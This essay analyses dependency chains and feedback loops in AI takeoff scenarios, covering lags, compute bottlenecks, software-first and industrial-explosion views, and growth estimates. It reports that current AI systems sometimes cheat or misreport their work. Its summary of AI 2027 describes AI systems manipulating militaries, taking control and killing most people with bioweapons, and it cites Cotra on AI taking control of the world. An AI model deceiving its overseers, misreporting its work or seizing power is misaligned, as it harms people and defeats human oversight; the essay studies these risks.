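# Dependency chains among technologies in AI takeoff scenarios, and where they might break

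## What a dependency chain is and how a link can fail

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it and transforms the economy. A fast takeoff would last months to a few years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design a still better machine. That machine could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

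People who argue about takeoff speed don't all measure the same thing. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives this definition in full. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value in 2020) to when it could readily automate 100%. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom starts later, at human-level AI, and ends at superintelligence.

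In Good's argument, going from one better machine to the next is a single step, but that step depends on a great deal of industry. A better AI needs better software or more compute, meaning the computing power that people use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. Compute comes from chips, which are made on silicon wafers in factories called fabs. Fabs need specialised machines, very pure materials, a lot of electricity, and staff who know how to handle problems. In many accounts of a fast takeoff, AI takes over these steps one after another, with each new capability producing the next. This sequence is a dependency chain, and each step is a link.

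The chain also forms three feedback loops, in which its output increases its own input.

One dependency chain runs through software alone. AI systems develop better training methods, data and code, which lead to better AI that does more of the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can use an improved system in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

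In another chain, AI designs better chips or better machines for making them, fabs turn the designs into hardware, and the extra compute makes it possible to train and run better AI.

The longest goes out into the physical economy. AI directs robots, the robots work mines and build power plants and factories, and the factories turn out more robots and more chips, which run more AI. (Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) draws the boundaries a little differently, separating chip technology from chip production.)

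The loops support one another. Robots could build the fabs that the chip loop needs, chips supply the compute for software research, and better software improves the AI that designs the chips and controls the robots. All three loops also depend on laboratory experiments to show whether new ideas work. A training method needs trial runs, a new transistor needs test wafers, and a new robot hand needs grip tests.

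A feedback loop in AI research does not guarantee explosive growth, because how progress grows depends on the links in the loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that better performance on general tasks may not improve the particular activities that hold research back, and that more research may not yield better systems. It concludes that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself".

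### Delay, rate limit and stop

Suppose an automated industry could double its capacity every year once it was running. A link can spoil this in three quite different ways.

A failed link can delay the start of growth. If the first site takes an extra three years to build, the growth that follows also comes three years late, but the industry still doubles every year.

A link can also limit the rate of growth. If an industry needs a machine that nothing can replace, and the number of those machines doubles only every four years, the industry doubles every four years too. Over twenty years it grows 32-fold instead of about a millionfold. A rate limit sets the industry back further the longer it lasts, whereas a three-year delay never sets it back by more than three years.

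A failed link can also stop the loop, because some input runs out or nobody can supply any more of it. The stop can be gradual, without anything breaking. If a loop's first pass adds 50% to capacity, the next 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on, every pass raises capacity, but the total never exceeds about 2.4 times the starting level.

The same obstacle can be a delay or a rate limit, depending on whether it recurs. A four-year wait for a new kind of factory is a delay if its successors take months to build, but a rate limit if every generation of factory takes another four years. So we need to know how often the loop must pass through a link, as well as how slow that link is.

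### How lag sets the pace

The time lag of a loop is how long one pass takes, whatever the effort put in. If each pass multiplies capacity by g and takes T years, then after t years the loop has made t/T passes and capacity is g^(t/T) times what it was. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln g

A loop that triples capacity (g = 3) on each two-year pass (T = 2) doubles it about every 1.3 years.

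The lag matters more than it might seem, because the doubling time is proportional to the lag but depends on the gain g only through its logarithm. Cutting the lag from two years to one halves the doubling time, to under eight months. To get the same improvement from a larger gain, each two-year pass would have to multiply capacity by 9 instead of 3, and halving the doubling time again would take a factor of 81. With a two-year lag, doubling every month would take a gain of nearly 17 million per pass.

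Ord calls this lag the generation time and argues that the usual mathematics of intelligence explosions neglects it. A common model says that capability A grows at a rate k × A^r. With r = 1 the growth is exponential. With r below 1 it keeps going but takes longer and longer over each doubling. With r above 1 the curve climbs so steeply that it reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. (Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity; the usual view is that the model stops matching reality at some earlier point.)

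In an equation like that, every improvement feeds back instantly. Ord shows that if each pass round the loop takes a fixed time, there is no singularity, however quickly the improvements grow from one pass to the next. A singularity requires the generation time, the length of each pass, to shrink towards zero. If it does, even modest gains per pass are enough. For example, if the first pass takes a year and each later pass takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many passes fit into two years. Real training runs and real buildings take some minimum time, so Ord expects any period of faster-than-exponential growth to end, most likely when the generation time can't be shortened further. Growth could still be very fast. An economy that copies its own equipment has a maximum growth rate, which it would reach by reinvesting everything it makes, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off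 an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

When a fast loop needs the output of a slow one, it eventually slows to the slow one's pace. Suppose that software doubles in quality every three months, the stock of chips doubles every two years, and research needs both in fixed proportion. Suppose also that there are initially sixteen times as many chips as the software can use. Research output then keeps pace with the software for nearly fourteen months, growing about 24-fold, until the spare chips run out. After that, output doubles only every two years, and further software progress goes unused. An observer at month twelve would have seen four doublings in a year and no sign of the coming slowdown.

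*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a similar result for AI research. If the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks account for a growing share of research costs and eventually determine how fast research progresses. Economists call necessary tasks that stay slow "weak links", and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several growth models in which they hold back an AI-driven acceleration.

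A chain can escape this limit if its slow part speeds up. Better AI might shorten the time it takes to build a fab, or might take over the human-only tasks faster than they pile up. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that in their model, bottlenecks (inputs whose scarcity limits output even when everything else is plentiful) do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. Much of the argument about takeoff therefore depends on whether the fast loops can speed up the slow ones before the slow ones start to limit them.

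### When one input can stand in for another

The example with chips and software assumed that neither could make up for a shortage of the other, but often one partly can. A research team short of chips can plan its experiments more carefully, and a team with chips to spare can try more things. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input replaces another. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and output can keep growing even if only the plentiful one increases. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits how far output can grow.

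The standard formula for this is the constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on equipment K and thinking labour L, it gives output Y as

Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is 1 minus 1 divided by the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

This is the average speed of a journey with half the distance covered at speed K and half at speed L. If K stays at 1, output is 1 when L is also 1. Ten times the labour raises output to 1.8, a hundred times raises it to 1.98, and unlimited labour raises it to 2. Even if the half travelled at speed L took no time, the other half would take as long as before, so the trip would still take half its original time.

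When the elasticity is closer to 1, fixed equipment limits output much less, at least eventually. The table shows output, relative to its starting level, as labour grows and equipment stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
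| 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

The ceilings in the last column match those in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which applies the formula to AI research, with compute as K and the pace of software progress as Y. With ten times the labour, the bottom three rows are nearly the same, although one has a ceiling of 32, another has a ceiling of about a thousand, and the last has none. Early experience with automated researchers may well not be enough to tell these cases apart.

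Forethought also gives reasons not to rely too heavily on the formula. Economists often estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but a takeoff could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because producers redesign their methods around whatever has become plentiful. The estimates also cover only increases in the number of workers, while much of AI progress would come from workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster.

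The ceiling in the formula is proportional to K, the amount of equipment. A shortage therefore stops growth only while the scarce input is fixed. Once that input starts to grow, the shortage limits the rate of growth instead. If chips are the scarce input and their number doubles every two years, output eventually doubles every two years too, however many artificial researchers there are.

### Why it matters where the chain breaks

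The answer affects how much warning people would get. Much of a takeoff in software could happen inside a company before outsiders saw it, whereas new mines and power plants are hard to miss. Ord adds that bigger jumps between model releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that intermediate systems do. Slow links can also hold back defence more than attack. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies and spreads itself, but people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine.

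The length of the chain also affects who would hold power. If software is enough, the advantage goes to whoever already has the most chips and the best algorithms, which might be a single company. Forethought expects a longer chain to spread power more widely, to the countries that supply the semiconductor industry and, if the chain includes mines and factories, to other countries with a strong industrial base.

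Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Until such a population exists, an AI that killed everyone would also destroy itself. Even so, Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical jobs. In a later issue of the newsletter, Cotra proposes measuring this dependence in each sector by how much output would fall if the people left. In every major sector, the drop would always have been 100%. Cotra says machines reach "adequacy" in a sector when the drop would first be smaller than that, and expects this to happen in AI research before AI production, which is the whole stack of chips, fabs and power plants.

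Forecasters disagree about how long the rest would take. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee use the same definition of self-sufficiency, but their forecasts for when AI will reach it differ by decades. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, has a median of fifty years and gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. Lee has said that it would be no surprise if AI had the necessary cognitive ability within ten years, but expects robot bodies, repairs, and know-how that nobody has written down to take up most of the remaining decades.

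## The view that software improves first and hardware follows

Good concluded in 1965 that the first machine to outdo people at all intellectual work would be "the last invention that man need ever make", because it could design its own successors. His argument is about design, and doesn't establish who would build those successors or how long that would take. The software-first view fills this gap by claiming that AI will improve its own software first, on existing chips, and become far more capable than people before it needs much new hardware. When it does need more chips, robots and factories, on this view, it will be clever enough to get them quickly.

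### Three loops with different lags

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill set out a detailed version of this view for the research group Forethought in March 2025. They describe three feedback loops, which differ in whose work AI takes over. In the software loop, AI does the work of researchers and engineers at AI companies. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work at firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. This produces better chips from the same number of chip factories. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical labour, from mining raw materials to running the factories, which increases the number of chips.

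The main lag in the software loop is training a leading AI model, which takes about three months, though fine-tuning a finished model takes much less time. In the chip technology loop, a fab needs months to adopt a new technology and many more to make a useful number of chips. In the chip production loop, a new fab takes years to build. The lags vary within a loop. A fab can often start printing a new Nvidia design straight away, but an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until ASML builds new machines and a chipmaker installs them.

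Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to take over the work in the same order, partly for reasons unrelated to lags. AI companies can observe their own researchers, generate the training data they need, and test most results on a computer. Chip engineers often learn through apprenticeships, inside firms that AI companies don't own. Their tasks are more varied, and they have to check results with physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

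Even if AI took over all three kinds of work on the same day, software would improve faster. If a fab takes three years to build and a round of software improvement takes three months, software can go through twelve rounds before the first new fab opens.

### Whether each loop would speed up

Automating a feedback loop with AI speeds up progress at first, but the speedup can fade as good ideas become harder to find. Progress keeps accelerating only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. The next doubling then takes less time because it has more than twice the resources.

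For software, Forethought estimates that each doubling of research labour yields 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the AI research workforce grows in step with software quality, then at 1.2 each doubling of quality takes about 89% as long as the one before, so progress speeds up gently. At 3.6, each doubling takes about 61% as long. At 0.4, it takes nearly three times as long, and the explosion ends almost at once.

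In chip technology, each doubling of all research inputs has historically yielded about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Doubling only the thinking, and not the laboratories, would yield less, though Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill still expect more than one doubling. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

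The table gives Forethought's estimates. The last column shows how much each loop could multiply effective compute before reaching physical limits. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it.

| Loop | Time lag | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months | 50% | – | a trillionfold |
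| Chip technology | many months | 65% | 75% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | years | 80% | 90% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

Forethought acknowledges that these are all rough judgements. The percentages apply once AI does all the work in a loop, and they leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow progress. The estimate of how much software could improve is especially rough. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill suppose that the first AI to match top human experts will need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn. Closing that gap accounts for five of the twelve factors of ten. The other seven are a guess about how far software could exceed the efficiency of the human brain.

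The software loop would start first, but it is also the least likely to keep accelerating. On these numbers, software progress alone is as likely as not to stop accelerating, and the takeoff would then depend on the slower loops. Forethought therefore describes three scenarios and considers all of them fairly plausible.

In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate growth. Growth has to wait for new fabs, so it starts at about the pace of AI progress in 2020 to 2024 and only later reaches doubling times of months or less. In the bumpy scenario, software improves rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows, and progress lulls until the hardware loops speed up. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI cuts the lags in chip technology and chip production before the software gains run out,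 so there is no noticeable lull.

Hardware follows closely behind software only in the rapid scenario. In the other two, significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and extensive construction.

### The industrial half of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a rapid takeoff, with dates, at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In March 2027 the company has an AI that writes code better than any person. By September it is running 300,000 copies of an AI better than any person at AI research, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human. By mid-2028 a successor is far beyond human geniuses in every field, but the physical economy has only begun to change.

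The industrial expansion starts with an arms race. American and Chinese AI systems each convince their own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. To arm faster, both governments create special economic zones, where AI plans production and the usual rules don't apply. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move in for the high pay, and the AI uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to guide them through every detail of building a factory.

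At this stage the AI does not need many robots, because people can do the physical work. It doesn't need many new factories either, because existing ones can be converted. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this conversion to the Second World War, when the United States switched car factories to making planes and tanks. In their scenario, the converted factories make robots, the robots help to build better factories, and most of the new capacity goes into building still more capacity. They guess that with superintelligent AI in charge, the conversion would go about five times as fast as it did in the war.

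By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. This robot economy would double in about a year on its own, but it doubles faster because it can buy materials and old equipment from the human economy. It depends on human mines at first, but by the time it outgrows them, its factories have already made huge numbers of mining machines and solar panels.

In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the arms race, but the building continues. The zones are overcrowded by the end of that year, and new ones open around the world. By early 2030 robots and factories have filled those as well, along with large parts of the ocean. The AI then expands into the places where people live, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. (The scenario also has a second ending, in which OpenBrain slows down.)

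Over these few years, economic growth speeds up about 30-fold. The world economy now doubles roughly every twenty years; at 30 times that pace it would double about every eight months. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that "much of this is guesswork" and are less certain about the later years than the earlier ones.

### How much AI research AI already does

The software part of this view is easier to check because the first link in the chain has partly formed. Chan and colleagues report that at the AI company Anthropic, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development that AI carried out by itself, under only broad human supervision, grew from 1% to 26%. OpenAI and Google also report using AI in nearly all their technical work.

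Anthropic's second figure is more informative than its first. *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a leading model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research. AI could write all the code while people still chose every experiment. Chan and colleagues also note that current systems sometimes cheat or misreport their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

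The best evidence on whether this help speeds up progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

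The doubling is uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Part of AI progress comes from using more training compute, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up four- to ninefold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to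 perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

How much labour it takes is itself in dispute. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at only about a fivefold speed-up in researchers' work. (Mythos is one of Anthropic's models.)

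In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's overall progress doubles in speed in March 2027. If METR's central estimate is right, and the two measures are comparable, Anthropic reached that point about five months sooner. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) also puts events several months ahead of the scenario (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Cotra thinks a naive reading of METR's result points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, have projected.

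However, the software loop does not yet sustain itself. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation have not reached the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. A faster software loop is also evidence only that software is moving first, not of how quickly hardware would follow.

### Whether smarter AI could shorten the slow links

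This view can hold even if the physical links are slow at first. Fabs can take years to build and robots can be scarce, as long as software improvements make AI far more capable than humans in the meantime and this AI can then shorten the delays.

Existing chips could support a large workforce of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A current model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher one working day. That makes about 20 million artificial researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's models. But they might be unable to make progress without more chips for their experiments.

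Moving from thinking to building is the harder step. An AI can plan an experiment in a second and still have to wait a month for the result. Chan and colleagues take the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously, but they accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because it takes time to run experiments, create supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations. If every round of industrial growth has to go through these steps, they limit its rate, however capable the AI is.

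One of Forethought's two replies is that the slowest steps often contribute only a little. Basic materials science, for example, can take a very long time to reach a chip, but chip design and better manufacturing machines drive more of the progress. This is a good reason not to judge a whole loop by its slowest part. The argument is weaker over a long takeoff, though, because the quick gains run out first. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill themselves expect companies to turn to slower sources of progress as this happens.

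Their other reply is that the fast steps will produce better AI, which will find ways to shorten the slow steps, for example by building fabs more quickly. The whole view depends on this claim, and they offer little direct evidence for it. It is plausible where a delay comes from poor planning, permits or a shortage of skilled people, but much less obvious where the delay is set by how long a physical process takes.

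In *AI 2027*, regulatory delays are easier to get around than equipment shortages. Special economic zones remove the regulatory delays, though outside them new medicines still move "excruciatingly" slowly through the American drug regulator. A shortage of equipment limits even software research. OpenBrain's 300,000 AI researchers, at 50 times human speed, do as much thinking as 15 million people, but algorithmic progress becomes only 50 times as fast because they don't have enough compute for their experiments.

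Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their fivefold speed-up in converting factories already allows for bottlenecks, though they are very uncertain about it. With that speed-up, a fab that takes three years to build would take about seven months. That is still more than twice the lag in the software loop, but short enough for very fast growth. However, the steps that more intelligence can't speed up must then add up to less than seven months. If they take a year, the best possible speed-up is threefold.

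## The view that robots and factories could soon reproduce themselves

On the software-first view, AI becomes far cleverer than people before industry starts to grow quickly. Other writers think industry could start growing quickly once AI is about as good as people. They argue that once AI can do ordinary human work, machines much like today's could build more of themselves fast enough to double industrial output in about a year. They call this an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows faster and faster because machines can build more machines without human labour.

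### Human hands come first

Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued for this view in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He noted that the world was making only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year and that good robot hands were expensive, while billions of human hands were idle for most of the day. He guessed that physical hand motions make up about 10% of work, because most people in rich countries sit in offices, and even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. An AI could take over those tasks and guide untrained workers by smartphone, as in *AI 2027*. A rich country could then put about ten times as much human effort into manual work.

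These workers would convert car factories to make robots. The car industry produces over 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman estimates that the same mass could instead make a billion human-sized robots, which allows 90 kilograms per robot if a car weighs a tonne and a half. An industry ten times as large would make ten billion robots a year, and human manual labour would soon no longer matter.

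How fast the robots could then multiply depends partly on what they cost. A $50,000 robot that did a top factory worker's job around the clock might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, so it would pay for itself within months. Shulman warns that this is only the financial return, because today's prices spread the cost of a factory over about ten years of production. To double in one year, the industry would have to build an extra factory for that year's robots alone, which raises the capital cost about tenfold. Shulman expects mass production, better designs and no longer paying people for mental work to reduce costs by about the same factor. The robot population would then double in less than a year, and later within months. Both tenfold figures are rough guesses, though, and the doubling time depends on how nearly they cancel.

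### Two estimates of the first doubling

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar developed the argument further in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages: people working under AI direction, then fully autonomous robot factories, and eventually nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at the atomic scale.

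They estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Directing workers better would double output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Running organisations better would triple it, based on the gap between top firms and average ones. Moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. The tripling looks generous. In figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, a factory at the 90th percentile makes only about 50% more per unit of input than the average factory, and part of that gap comes from pricing, location and measurement error, which better management can't change.

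For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long robots and the other machines they work with would take to double in number, given today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years.

Their first method estimates how long factories would take to produce their own value in new equipment. In 2022 American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value, meaning the value of what they made minus the cost of what they bought from other firms. (The note mistakenly has billions. For value added, FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026) gives $2.28 trillion in 2017 prices, and the Commerce Department figures in Opportimes (2026) give $2.65 trillion in current prices.) Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years, assuming new equipment sits idle until the doubling is complete.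 If each new machine immediately started making others, the same figures would give 1.4 years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their calculation for factors it omits. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and labour makes up very roughly half the cost of new equipment. On the other hand, robot factories could run day and night, and superhuman management might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They settle on a doubling time of a year or less. But the method covers only manufacturing. Factories buy steel, electricity and parts from suppliers whose own equipment would also have to double.

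The second method is to estimate how quickly a humanoid robot could earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with AI controlling it, perhaps do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Here too, Davidson and Hadshar correct for the cost of new factories, as Shulman did. They add that building in a hurry is expensive, because doubling the robots in five months would mean putting up factories in weeks instead of a year or two. They think both costs become manageable at a doubling time of around two years, because a robot then has time to earn six times as much as it would in five months, while the factory costs only five times as much. (Two years is only 4.8 times as long as five months, but the factory is only part of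 a robot's price, so their conclusion probably still holds.) This moves the estimate to between one and two years. They then suppose that half of today's robot price goes to human thinking that AI would do almost for free, which brings the estimate back to about a year or less, though they trust this method less than the first.

Both results depend on robots that can do everything a human body can. Davidson and Hadshar end their appendix with a longer real-world figure, "on the order of a few years", though their main text says about a year. They point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years when demand was strong.

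### How quickly the doublings could speed up

Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same industry can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on robots, so they looked at how many times production has to double in other industries before costs halve. It takes one to ten doublings for chemicals, two to ten for energy, and about three for the economy as a whole, but took only a fifth of a doubling for computer chips under Moore's law. The one figure for robots, a single doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish the underlying data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

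Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three eighteen months, and the next three nine months, so after five and a quarter years there are 512 times as many robots. Reaching that number would take seven years if the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, and about two years if it doubled after every one.

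Growth like this can't continue for long unless the time lag shrinks too. Learning curves don't show whether it will, because they measure cost, and a factory that costs half as much may still take just as long to build. Davidson and Hadshar also caution that other equipment might get cheaper more slowly than robots and hold the whole system back. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, but that estimate relies on comparisons with living things and on technology nobody has yet.

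### What the whole economy would need to copy itself

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), checks these rough estimates against official records of the whole American economy. His agreement with Forethought is not fully independent, since Davidson and Hadshar thank him for suggesting their first method, but his calculation includes the suppliers theirs leaves out.

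The analysis starts from an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. The column for car-making, for example, shows how many dollars of steel, plastic and electricity go into each dollar's worth of cars. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

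An industry needs equipment and buildings as well as ingredients, so Binder adds two more tables to calculate growth. One shows how much of each kind of equipment and building an industry has installed per dollar of yearly output, and the other shows how much wears out each year. The tables cover 398 industries.

If people consume nothing and every industry reinvests its output, that output can go only into ingredients for other products, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new equipment. For all industries together, this gives

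x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of yearly outputs, and g is the growth rate. A gives the ingredients per dollar of output, D the replacements, and B the installed equipment. The maximum growth rate is the highest g at which some mix of industries balances the two sides. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

A made-up economy with two industries, one making machines and the other making steel, shows how this works. To produce $100 of machines a year, the machine factory uses $50 of steel and has $75 of machines installed. To produce that steel, the steelworks need another $50 of machines. The economy therefore has $125 of machines, and a tenth of them wear out each year. Of the $100 of new machines, $12.50 go to replacements, which leaves $87.50 for expansion. Dividing 87.50 by 125 gives a growth rate of 0.7 a year, so the economy doubles about once a year.

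If the steelworks need $100 of machines instead of $50, the economy has $175 of machines, loses $17.50 to wear, and has $82.50 left for expansion. Growth falls to 0.47 a year and a doubling takes almost eighteen months, even though the machine factory hasn't changed.

Growth also depends on the mix of industries. In this example, machine output has to be twice steel output, and any extra steel goes to waste. The real American economy is far from the mix that would grow fastest. In that mix, machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to 20%. Binder expects the shift to take several years.

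The table below shows Binder's maximum annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets. The rates compound continuously, so an economy growing at 0.61 is 84% larger after a year.

| How hard plants run | Labour is free | Robots and compute at expected cost | Robots and compute at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (14 months) | 0.56 (15 months) | 0.33 (25 months) |
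| Round the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 (10 months) | 0.79 (11 months) | 0.46 (18 months) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (6 months) | 1.26 (7 months) | 0.69 (12 months) |

The first column leaves out the cost of workers. The second includes the cost of replacing them with robot bodies, at $30,000 each, and AI running in data centres. Binder uses a middle estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, which implies that one server with eight AI chips could replace more than a hundred workers. Robots and data centres then make up only about 2% of the economy's output, so paying for them hardly slows growth.

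A tenfold increase in costs slows growth much more, by about 40%. Binder revised the calculation on 9 May 2026 to make the robot and compute figures more realistic, which lowered the growth rates moderately. In an article that August, Binder still wrote that a tenfold increase in these costs would make no significant difference, which seems inconsistent with the revised table. The estimated cost of compute could also be wrong by much more than a factor of ten, because plausible estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of ten thousand. Binder expects the cost of running AI to keep falling, so even a large error might only delay fast growth.

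Binder also estimates the effect of time lags. With plants running round the clock, a two-year wait for every new building would cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 a year. Growth would continue because the economy can start more buildings while it waits for the first ones. With shorter lags, and an allowance for more expensive mining and energy, Binder arrives at 0.59 a year, or a doubling every fourteen months.

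Today's economy grows far more slowly than this even though its factories are the same. Binder explains that the economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. Building factories faster would achieve little, because nobody would be free to work in them. An economy that could manufacture its workers would have a reason to reinvest much more. If it reinvested half its output, it would double in size every twenty months.

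### What the calculation takes for granted

Binder assumes that the research is finished and that AI and robots can already do every job the growing economy needs. He doesn't calculate how likely that is or when it will happen. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder comes close to agreeing when he argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, which "may be right, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics".

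Binder expects full automation mainly because an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and later used remote machines for surgery and underwater construction. These examples show that machines can do skilled work when something intelligent controls them, but they are weaker evidence that cheap, mass-produced machines could do all the work of mines, building sites and fabs.

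The tables also average over many different products. A dollar of electronics might be a simple circuit board or an advanced AI chip that only a few factories can make. An average for the whole industry could hide a shortage of one essential part. The calculation also assumes that doubling every input doubles the output, with no loss from expanding a complicated industry very quickly.

Binder's estimate is also too low because it assumes the production methods of 2017, which firms chose because workers were expensive and money was cheap to borrow. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and borrowing expensive, so other methods would work better. Such an economy would not need offices, canteens or drivers' cabs, and it would have less use for machines that last thirty years. If output doubled every year, the economy would be about a billion times larger by the time such a machine wore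 out, so a cheaper machine with a shorter life would be a better investment.

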